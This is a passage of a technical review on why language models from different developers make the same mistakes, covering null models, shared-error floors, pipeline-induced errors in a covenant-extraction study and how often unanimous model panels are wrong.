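The leaderboard measurements don't subtract a shared outcome in this way, but they do depend on a *null model*, the pattern of agreement researchers assume independent models would show. Researchers compare the agreement they observe with this pattern. If the null model treats all questions alike, independent models can look correlated.

Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so a null model based only on accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9%. Both are actually wrong on 15.25%, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions. The correlation between their errors is about 0.30.

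Tempting wrong options have a similar effect on error agreement. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of each model's wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models that both err will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time. This is almost exactly the average rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

Models can also favour certain positions in a list of options, such as the first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore replaces the one-third baseline for four-option questions with one that shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves these preferences. Its test used only 46 questions, too few to determine how much of the overlap the preferences explain.

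*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives the most thorough version of this criticism. *Monoculture* means that many decisions depend on the same or very similar models, so they fail together. The paper reanalyses the two leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

Their null model uses *item response theory*, a method for designing tests for people. It gives each test taker an ability, θ, and each question two numbers: *d*, which is higher for easier questions, and *a*, which measures how strongly success depends on ability. The probability of a right answer is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For a language model with θ = 0.5 and questions with *a* = 1, that probability is 93% when *d* is 1 and 31% when *d* is −1.

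Jo and colleagues estimated all these numbers from the leaderboard results. They then scored each result as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, subtracted the predicted probability, and measured the correlation between the remainders for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty would predict.

Assuming that every question was equally difficult produced strong correlations, slightly higher than those from the earlier methods. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially on both leaderboards. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative, which means that those models agreed less than expected under the null model. The obvious explanation is that models fail together mainly because some questions are hard.

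But "difficulty" here includes how tempting each wrong answer is. Jo and colleagues fitted a separate difficulty to each answer option, so the 14,042 HELM questions became 56,168 items. A model gets an item right if it chooses the correct option or avoids a wrong one. Suppose a common misconception leads 80% of models to choose option B. Avoiding B is then a difficult item, which most models fail. The null model predicts that they will choose B, so their agreement on it adds little or nothing to the excess correlation.

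Adjusting the correlation makes sense for testing whether particular models resemble each other more than models in general do. But a system that accepts agreed answers is at risk when every model is prone to choose the same wrong answer, and the adjusted correlation can be zero on those questions.

### Which models set the difficulty

The estimates also depend on which models a study includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, the excess correlation among them nearly disappeared. It returned as they added models from other developers.

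A question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks extremely hard when only OpenAI models are tested. But if models from other developers get it right, the question can't be that hard, and the OpenAI models' shared failure needs another explanation.

Jo and colleagues saw the same effect in a more controlled experiment, and wrote that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists." They trained 57 simple classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to behave alike. The forests showed little correlation when analysed alone. Their correlation became visible once the analysis included other kinds of classifiers and 25 artificial ones whose successes were random and independent.

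The HELM result therefore has two possible explanations, and Jo and colleagues could not tell which is right. The models may make mistakes independently once the difficulty of the questions is accounted for, or they may all be so alike that their shared weaknesses look like difficulty.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement. With three language models, each question has eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. A null model can sort the questions into eight types, one for each pattern, and give each language model a probability of 0 or 1 of being right on each type. Once we know a question's type, each language model's result is fixed, so the language models count as independent even if all three always fail together.

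A second theorem shows that the unexplained correlation between any two models shrinks to zero as null models become flexible enough to fit the data. In the leaderboard data, the correlations moved towards zero as Jo and colleagues added more kinds of ability to the null models.

These theorems show that "more agreement than expected" has no meaning until someone decides which causes of agreement to expect. They are not evidence that language models are independent. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the expected causes on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models, and investigating when the results differ.

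### What difficulty cannot explain

A question's difficulty is the same for every pair of models, so it can't explain why some equally accurate pairs share more errors than others. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing both a developer and an architecture added 14 points to a pair's error agreement on the Hugging Face questions.

Jo and colleagues found something similar when they represented each model with two kinds of ability. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched the models' makers and families more closely than they matched accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one that closely followed accuracy, which left open whether there is monoculture there too.

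Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models would fail together. They had 38 models write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much two models' responses had in common by compressing them together, since a compressor saves space when text repeats similar patterns. The measure corrects for length and character frequency.

On ten tests, pairs of models whose writing was less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but negative on every test. The baseline for shared wrong answers accounted for how often other models' errors matched on the same questions, so tempting wrong options alone are unlikely to explain the result. Tieman and Markou also controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning.

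When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose panels of five models, a majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar accuracy.

Some of the overlap in models' mistakes comes from similarities between particular models. A larger share is common to nearly all pairs of models, and hard questions and tempting wrong answers may account for much of it.

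### Why joint failure matters whatever its cause

Someone who accepts agreed answers needs to know how often the models will agree on a wrong one, whatever the reason. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, a null model with the right difficulties would show no excess correlation. The two language models would still both be wrong on 15.25% of the questions, and if the questions were yes-or-no, they would give the same wrong answer each time. The criticism by Jo and colleagues changes the explanation of shared errors but does not make agreed answers more reliable.

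Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this risk when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The formula holds whatever causes the correlation.

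A more accurate model can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 10% lowers it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, using probes, simple classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual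 pairs, so a buyer would learn much more by testing the pair than by checking who made the models.

For three or more models, even exact figures for every pair are not enough. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. Two very different patterns fit these figures:

- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is wrong.
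- On a quarter of the questions all three are right, and on the rest exactly two are wrong.

When every pair of models has an error correlation of zero, three models may all fail together on 25% of the questions, as in one case here, or never, as in the other. Chen proves that, in general, you cannot determine how often a larger panel fails together from the correlations between pairs.

Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen puts it between 3% and 8%.

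A majority vote can also be wrong much more often than all the models are wrong at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. On about one question in seven, the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests, which may understate how often models fail together in ordinary use, where they have no list of answers to choose from. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model when options were given, but every model got 10 of the questions wrong without them. Models that fail on an open question may still give different wrong answers, which a comparison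 would reveal, and Chen did not separately count how often they all gave the same one.

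## Why models from different developers share errors

The cause of a shared error determines what will remove it. If two models learned the same mistake in training, a third model with different training may expose it. If the mistake comes from instructions or documents that the system gives to every model, a third model will probably repeat it.

The evidence is much better for the second kind of cause, because anyone who runs a panel can change one thing in the prompt and hold everything else fixed. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can retrain their models on different text to see which errors disappear, so most explanations of what happens inside commercial models are guesses from indirect evidence. Spiro, for example, lists overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons for the correlated forecasts, but tests none of them.

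### Overlapping training text

The most common explanation is that the models learned from the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of AI and human legal judgments, suggests that many leading models may draw on overlapping collections of web pages, such as those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. If a misconception is widespread on the web, each model could learn it separately.

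*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues that models share errors because they learn from the same web text. It finds that models from four families make similar mistakes about the world's writing systems, and argues that the models differ in nearly everything else. But the models also have similar training goals and answered the same questions, and either could contribute to the shared mistakes. The evidence would be much stronger if a model trained on different text avoided them.

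*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of shared errors. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. Similar training text, misleading questions, or a faulty answer key could each produce this pattern. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. The answer key is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, while similar training text and misleading questions both remain possible explanations.

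What the errors have in common can further narrow down the possible causes. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examined models' estimates of how strongly each of several variables affects an outcome when the others stay fixed. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of about 0.96, although measuring both against the same true values can inflate the correlation, as it did for Spiro's forecasts.

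Part of the overlap came from confusing a variable's overall relationship to an outcome with its relationship when other variables are held fixed. Houses with more rooms usually cost more, but among houses of equal size an extra room may add little. The models' errors tended towards the overall relationship when the question was about the relationship with other variables held fixed. Removing this component lowered the correlation between errors on real datasets with closely related variables, but the correlation remained on an artificial test with randomised data, so something else explains the rest of the shared error. The models may have learned the confusion from similar text, or they may all have misread the question.

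Overlapping text is probably an important cause, but none of these studies measures how much of the shared error it produces.

### Similar tuning and copied outputs

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then train it on examples of requests and good responses, which is called *instruction tuning*, and often on human preferences too. If developers tune their models in similar ways, the models could become more alike even when their original training text differs.

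Some of the evidence comes from open-ended writing, where there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' responses to the same requests were 71% to 82% similar on average, by a measure of meaning. It suggested shared data or training on AI-generated text as possible causes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the baseline for comparison was responses to unrelated requests. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than a poem and a recipe do, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of the original effect came from answering the same request.

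In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this similarity begins. In controlled experiments, they found that tuning data could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Prompting alone could make base models converge much as tuned ones do. If this holds for large commercial models, a developer can't make a model independent just by tuning it differently. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning strengthens the tendency of more accurate models to make similar mistakes.

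A study of random numbers complicates this account. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that open models assign to each number when asked to pick one at random. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, but after instruction tuning they almost never did, so tuning appears to have introduced the habit of avoiding them. Fortier and colleagues might reply that a different prompt would have brought out the same habit in the base models.

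Tuning can make each model more predictable without making a panel of models unanimous. When models were asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, the most likely choice was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format that Ansari analysed. For larger ranges, no number was the most likely choice in more than 42% of the combinations. One small Gemma model picked 17 almost every time when the range was 1 to 30, but other models had different most likely choices.

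Developers can also pass errors on directly by training one model on another's outputs, a method called *distillation*. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that practitioners already train on the outputs of strong competing models, and that a model which reproduces its training data will expose models trained on its outputs to that data. Two companies' models could then inherit the same errors without the companies sharing any original text.

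*ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a planted error. The teacher model sometimes wrote a made-up ID as the seventh item in a list, which it did in 18.5% of samples. The student never wrote that ID before training. Whether it learned to make such errors depended on the training objective:

- *Forward KL* penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The student went on to write an invented ID in the seventh position in 12.3% of samples.
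- *Reverse KL* penalises the student for writing things that the teacher finds improbable. It lets the student ignore some of what the teacher does, and this student wrote no invented IDs.

Even under forward KL, only a minority of the invented IDs began like the planted one. The student mostly learned to invent an ID at that point in the list. Two such students could fail on the same item and still give different answers, so comparing their answers would expose the error. The experiment is good evidence that distillation can spread mistakes, but it can't show how many of the errors shared by commercial models arose this way.

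### Agreement about random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters, and told the models to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but several pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. The correlation was as high as 0.35, and the pattern was similar with and without randomness in the models' sampling.

They concluded that shared factual knowledge can't be the only reason models agree, and attributed the result to *inductive biases*, or built-in tendencies to favour some answers over others. The first conclusion follows, since knowing facts doesn't help anyone choose a letter, but the attribution to inductive biases calls for more caution.

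The models may agree simply because they favour the same letter. Suppose two models each choose A 70% of the time and each of the other three letters 10% of the time, regardless of the string. They would agree on 52% of the prompts (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), about twice the 25% expected if they chose evenly.

But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. Like CAPA, it adjusts for chance, but it calculates expected agreement from how often each model uses each letter. In the example, observed and expected agreement are both 52%, so kappa is zero. Even a strong fixed preference for one letter could not produce 0.35.

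Two models could agree because they react to the string in the same way. If the characters come from the 94 printable ASCII characters, about 75% of the strings contain at least one capital A, B, C or D, and both models might tend to copy the first such letter. If a cue like this led both models to the same answer on 35% of the strings and they chose evenly at random on the rest, kappa would be exactly 0.35.

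The control shows that models can respond alike to meaningless features of a prompt. It can't show whether architecture or training is responsible, because models could also learn these responses from similar text. The 0.35 figure is the highest for any pair, and that pair may have come from a single developer, since the five models included two from OpenAI and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

These habits matter on real questions mainly when models don't know the answer, because a cue in the prompt can then lead them all to the same wrong guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Errors caused by missing knowledge should recur on the same questions wherever the options are placed, while errors caused by a preference for one letter should keep landing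 on that letter.

Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results followed the answer letter. But it depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options, little structure remained, and much of that came from closely related models such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. Letter preferences can look like a shared gap in knowledge, but they explained much less among the other 23 models.

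A tendency to say yes can have a larger effect. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether claims were true and found that many accepted too many false ones. If one model accepts 60% of false claims and another accepts 70%, at least 30% of the false claims must be accepted by both, because the two figures total 130%. In just over half of the pairs they tested, the error rates in the models' written answers were high enough to force some overlap. A developer could reduce this forced overlap by making either model less inclined to agree, without increasing the differences in what the two models know.

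### Causes outside the models

Whoever runs a panel of models also chooses what they read and how the question is asked, and using models from different developers doesn't change those choices. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) combined judges from different model families to reduce the effect of any one model's cultural blind spots. On the systems that seldom gave harmful or inappropriate responses, the panel still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found. The judges may all have learned too little about the cultures involved, but working from the same kind of instructions and examples may also have led them to miss violations, and the result can't separate these causes.

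Ali isolated the effect of shared examples by studying one model at a time. A model's knowledge does not change between passes through a test, so it can't explain why the model gets a group of questions right together on some passes and wrong together on others. Ali found no such pattern in any of 12 runs where each answer had its own random seed. The pattern appeared when the questions shared a random seed, and in both runs where all questions in a pass shared the same worked examples. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B was copying the examples' answer letters.

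This is direct evidence that a prompt can make models commit the same errors, although the models were small. The best evidence from a working system is Gun's study of annual reports, which shows both the shared errors and the rules that caused them.

### The covenant study

Gun wanted to know which companies disclosed a numerical limit in a debt contract, known as a covenant threshold. The four models were two versions of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. All of them worked within the same pipeline:

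- Fixed keyword rules selected passages from each document, and every model read the same ones.
- Every model received the same prompt, which told it what kinds of clause to record and to support each record with a quotation.
- Software discarded a record if it couldn't find the quotation in the passage, if the limit was not a plain number, or if the model had labelled the contract as something other than debt.

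A company's report counted as positive if at least one record survived. The pipeline had also processed debt contracts attached to some reports as exhibits. Gun changed one rule, whether thresholds found only in those exhibits should count, and left the models' answers unchanged.

Counting the exhibits raised each model's positive rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from 20–22% to 23–25%. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. In 310 reports, all four models switched from no to yes. A process that sent only disagreements to a person would have accepted the models' answers on all 310 with or without the exhibits, even though those answers were opposite.

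The choice of rule also affected the size of the trend a researcher would find. Without the exhibits, the share of companies disclosing a threshold appeared to rise by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, but the rise was under 8 points when the exhibits were included. The models agreed with one another about the trend in both cases.

Gun checked the unanimous answers by having newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read 420 sampled reports in full, including exhibits, and resolving their disagreements by hand. This review confirmed a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four original models had found one, and found a threshold in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses from a separate check, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no threshold" answers were wrong, with a range of 2.5% to 9.2%. All four models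 missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that stated one.

Gun then traced each of the 16 sampled misses to a rule that all four models shared.

| Why all four models missed the threshold | Reports |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The selection rules left the clause out | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the software accepted only numbers | 2 |
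| The software could not match a quotation that ran across a page break | 1 |

In the last case, all four models found the threshold, a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2 to 1. The software rejected all four correct answers because the models' quotations left out the page number in the middle of the sentence.

Half of the misses arose because Gun defined a threshold more broadly than the prompt did. Counting only ordinary tests that a borrower must keep meeting lowers the estimated error rate among unanimous noes from 5% to about 1%. The readers were also language models, so the estimate is too low if both overlooked a threshold. Gun labeled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' labels, and mostly agreed with them.

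The models themselves shared some errors. Gun also asked 12 models from nine developers a broader question about passages from 500 documents, and compared their answers with those of a stronger model that was given the same passages. A typical pair of models both differed from the stronger model 5.5 times as often as they would have if they had differed independently. Passage selection can't explain this, because the stronger model was given no other text. Correcting seven errors that Gun found in the stronger model's answers barely changed the figure. The models may have had similar biases, or some documents may have been hard for all of them.

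### Why comparing answers can't reveal a common error

Gun proves a short lemma that explains why disagreement hardly moved. Each model's answer is the true value plus two errors, one that every model has in common and one of its own:

answer = true value + common error + own error

Suppose a company owes $100 million, $20 million of which appears only in an exhibit. Model A overstates whatever it reads by $1 million, and model B understates it by $2 million.

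| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit left out | $81 million | $78 million | $3 million |
| Exhibit included | $101 million | $98 million | $3 million |

Leaving out the exhibit makes both answers about a fifth too low, but they differ by $3 million with or without it. Subtracting one answer from the other removes both the common error and the true value, so the difference depends only on the models' own errors.

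The same thing happens with yes-or-no answers. If a threshold appears only in the exhibit, both models answer no without the exhibit and yes with it. Because they agree both times, any measure based on whether answers match, including the rate of unanimity, will miss the change.

More elaborate statistics did not solve the problem. When Gun counted the exhibits, Cohen's kappa rose for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, fell for every pair. Both measures depend on how often the models answer yes, and counting the exhibits changed that rate. Gun also tried a standard method that infers the truth from the pattern of votes. This method put the chance that a unanimous no was wrong at less than 1 in 10,000, when the full readings suggested about 1 in 20.

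The lemma holds for any shared error, including a misconception that every model learned in training, but the lemma alone doesn't show where errors come from. Gun could identify the cause only by changing a rule and reading the original reports.

### When replacing the models helps

If the selection rules leave out a clause, no model on the panel can find it, however capable. Gun later ran two more models through the pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash Next. Counting exhibits raised the positive rate of each by 2.8 points, and disagreement again barely changed. In 270 of the 310 reports where the original four models had switched together, the two added models switched too.

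A better model can't fix errors caused by a prompt with the wrong instructions, because a model that follows those instructions will leave out the same clauses as the other models. The operator has to change the prompt, the passages or the software that processes the answers.

The exception is a prompt that misleads models without forcing an error. In 56 reports, all four original models found a genuine debt covenant but labelled its contract as something else, usually a regulatory requirement, so the software discarded the covenant. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its list of regulatory terms included some also used in loan contracts. GPT-OSS repeated the error in 47 of these reports, but Qwen 3.8 Flash Next counted 41 of them correctly. The outcome depended on each model's judgment, so a different model could help.

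Varying the prompt can help even when the model stays the same. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 prompts, each directing the model to check a different aspect of a proof, with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. For both models tested, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, the varied prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts on average across the datasets. Combining all 12 into one long prompt did little better than a basic prompt, so the gain did not come simply from listing more things to check. This supports giving panel members different instructions, but the panel would still miss an error in a passage left out of every prompt.

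## How often unanimous answers turn out wrong

Researchers measure unanimous errors in two ways. The *shared-error floor* is the fraction of all questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. It is a floor because no voting rule can detect these errors. The second measure is the fraction of unanimous answers that are wrong, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to accept a unanimous answer.

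Suppose all the models on a panel give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. This share is the floor. If the panel is unanimous on 90% of questions, about 1 in 30 of its unanimous answers is wrong. If it is unanimous on only 13%, nearly 1 in 4 is wrong. The error rate among unanimous answers is the floor divided by the share of questions on which the panel is unanimous, so a paper that reports only the floor can make a panel seem much safer than it is.

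Gorbett and colleagues estimated how often a claim is false when two openly available models both judge it true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, their estimates for a typical pair were 8% to 37% on three datasets and below 3% on a set of simple statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Half of the claims in these tests were false, so the risk would be lower in a system that mostly checks true ones.

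### The best case for agreement

In Liu's jury study, the four models each solved every problem once, without seeing one another's work. Liu chose whichever of Qwen's twelve candidate solutions matched the most answers from the other models.

The gain over self-consistency was largest on AIME 2024, at 20 percentage points. It was 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, and between 0.5 and 6.7 points on the other five tests. The panel also did at least as well as four models trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for the trained scorers.

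Liu attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. To separate this effect from accuracy, Liu compared panels of different models with panels of repeated samples that were equally accurate on average. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the advantage almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

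The panel can also answer directly, with the user accepting an answer only when all four models agree. Liu's figures give both error rates for this rule.

| Test | Questions | Panel unanimous | Unanimously wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 53.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
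| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 48.0% | 14.3% | 29.8% |

On MATH-500, a user could accept the 85% of answers that were unanimous and be wrong about once in 200. On AIME, none of the unanimous answers were wrong, but the panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60 problems, so the true error rate for unanimous answers could be as high as about 17%.

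Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics. That fits MATH-500 and AIME, but on OlympiadBench about 1 in 13 unanimous answers was wrong. The choice of figure matters a lot on GPQA, where the floor is only 3% but 6 of the 26 unanimous answers were wrong.

### A formula for the shared-error floor

Liu also derived a formula that predicts the floor from four numbers:

- *M*, the number of models.
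- *a*, their average accuracy.
- *ρ*, the average correlation between two models' errors.
- *s*, the shared-misconception rate, which is the chance that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the other models.

The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that the models err independently on questions of the same difficulty. The more the difficulty varies, the more the models' errors coincide. The calculation has three steps:

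- Set k = 1/ρ − 1.
- Multiply together the fractions ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j) for j = 0, 1, and so on up to M − 1. The result is the chance that every model is wrong.
- Multiply by sᴹ, the chance that all the wrong models give the same popular wrong answer.

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.4 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.5. Then k is 1.5 and (1 − a)k is 0.45. The four fractions show how each failure makes the next one more likely:

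| Model | Chance of being wrong if all earlier models are |
|---|---|
| First | 0.45 / 1.5 = 30% |
| Second | 1.45 / 2.5 = 58% |
| Third | 2.45 / 3.5 = 70% |
| Fourth | 3.45 / 4.5 = 77% |

All four models are wrong on 9.3% of questions. They give the same wrong answer on one sixteenth of those (0.5⁴), so the floor for unanimous errors is about 0.6% of all questions. If the models erred independently, all four would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions (0.3⁴), and the floor would be 0.05%. Correlation makes unanimous errors more than eleven times as common.

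The same assumptions imply that all four models are right on 45% of questions. About 1.3% of unanimous answers are therefore wrong, compared with 0.2% if the models erred independently. Adding a fifth model would cut the 1.3% to about 0.6%.

The result depends heavily on the shared-misconception rate, because the formula raises that rate to the power of the number of models. If the rate is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the floor is 6.1%, and 12% of unanimous answers are wrong.

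An average rate can also understate the floor. Suppose the rate is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the floor is 3.1%, five times the original figure, because nearly all the unanimous errors come from the questions with a tempting wrong answer. This may be one reason the formula predicted a floor of 0.5% on OlympiadBench, where Liu measured 4.0%. A refined version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted 2.2%. Across all seven tests, its predictions missed the measured floor by an average of 0.9 points.

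Estimating the accuracy, correlation and misconception rate requires questions with known answers. Liu suggests a few hundred are enough, but anyone who has those can count the panel's unanimous errors directly. The formula is more useful for predicting what would happen if the panel changed.

### The six GPQA errors and the low scores

Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. In two of them the models were right and the grader rejected their wording. One answer gave the correct pH values in a sentence, and another read "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". Liu counts the other four as real errors:

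- The models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole when the key gave it per gram, as described earlier.
- They linked an absorption line to the 21 cm line of hydrogen, while the key named the cold atomic gas between stars. Atomic hydrogen produces that line, so the models may have been closer to the key than the grade suggests.
- They calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the key said 3,536. The numbers differ by a factor of √2, so the models probably shared an assumption and did not all slip in the arithmetic.
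- They identified the right fluorine compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

Removing the two grading mistakes lowers the floor from 3% to 2% and the share of unanimous answers that were wrong from 23% to 15%. A single question changes that share by about four points, so neither 23% nor 15% is precise.

The panel's overall score on GPQA is also strangely low, at 36.9%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, one of the panel's members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% on a 48-question sample. Liu reports grading GPQA by matching the letter of the chosen option, but the answers in the six cases are numbers and phrases, so the models probably answered without seeing the options.

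Asking questions without answer options could by itself lower the scores a great deal. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without. Open answers also give a strict grader more chances to reject a correct response or treat two equivalent answers as a disagreement. Liu's inspection corrects for these grading errors among the unanimous errors, but not among the much larger number of answers counted as split.

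The MMLU-Pro result raises a similar doubt. The panel scored 45.8%, again far below what such models usually achieve. Liu attributes the 14.3% floor to the test's ten options, which supposedly force wrong answers to coincide. But ten options should produce fewer accidental matches than four. If four models all err and each picks a wrong option at random, they all match 1 time in 27 when there are three wrong options and 1 time in 729 when there are nine.

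Tempting wrong options could still lead the models to choose the same wrong answer. A grading fault could also make them count as unanimously wrong, if all four gave the right answer in a form the grader did not accept. Until someone checks these answers by hand, the MMLU-Pro figures are weak evidence that the models share misconceptions.

### When one model agrees with itself

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports much less favourable results, but mostly for self-consistency. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in all, on GPQA and AIME. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher. The link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ordered the answers perfectly.

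When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is easier to interpret alongside the error rate for the remaining answers, which can be calculated from the published averages.

| Model on GPQA | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, of those | Wrong, of the rest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
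| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

Every model, including GPT-4.1, was more likely to be right when its answers showed high agreement. But GPT-4.1 agreed with itself so often that its agreement was weak evidence of a correct answer. It was wrong on 48% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 52% of all questions. It was also slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, despite being more consistent.

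Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. On a sample of 48 questions, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions, chance could explain part of the drop. The model's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 35% of the questions.

Requiring a model to give the same answer in every order of the options removes agreement caused by a preference for one letter, but many errors remain. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same answer in all eight orders on 46% of questions, and 18.2% of those answers were wrong. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 35% and 17.8%.

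*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also compares models from different developers on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each of three Claude models on 48% to 63% of the questions.

| Paired with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

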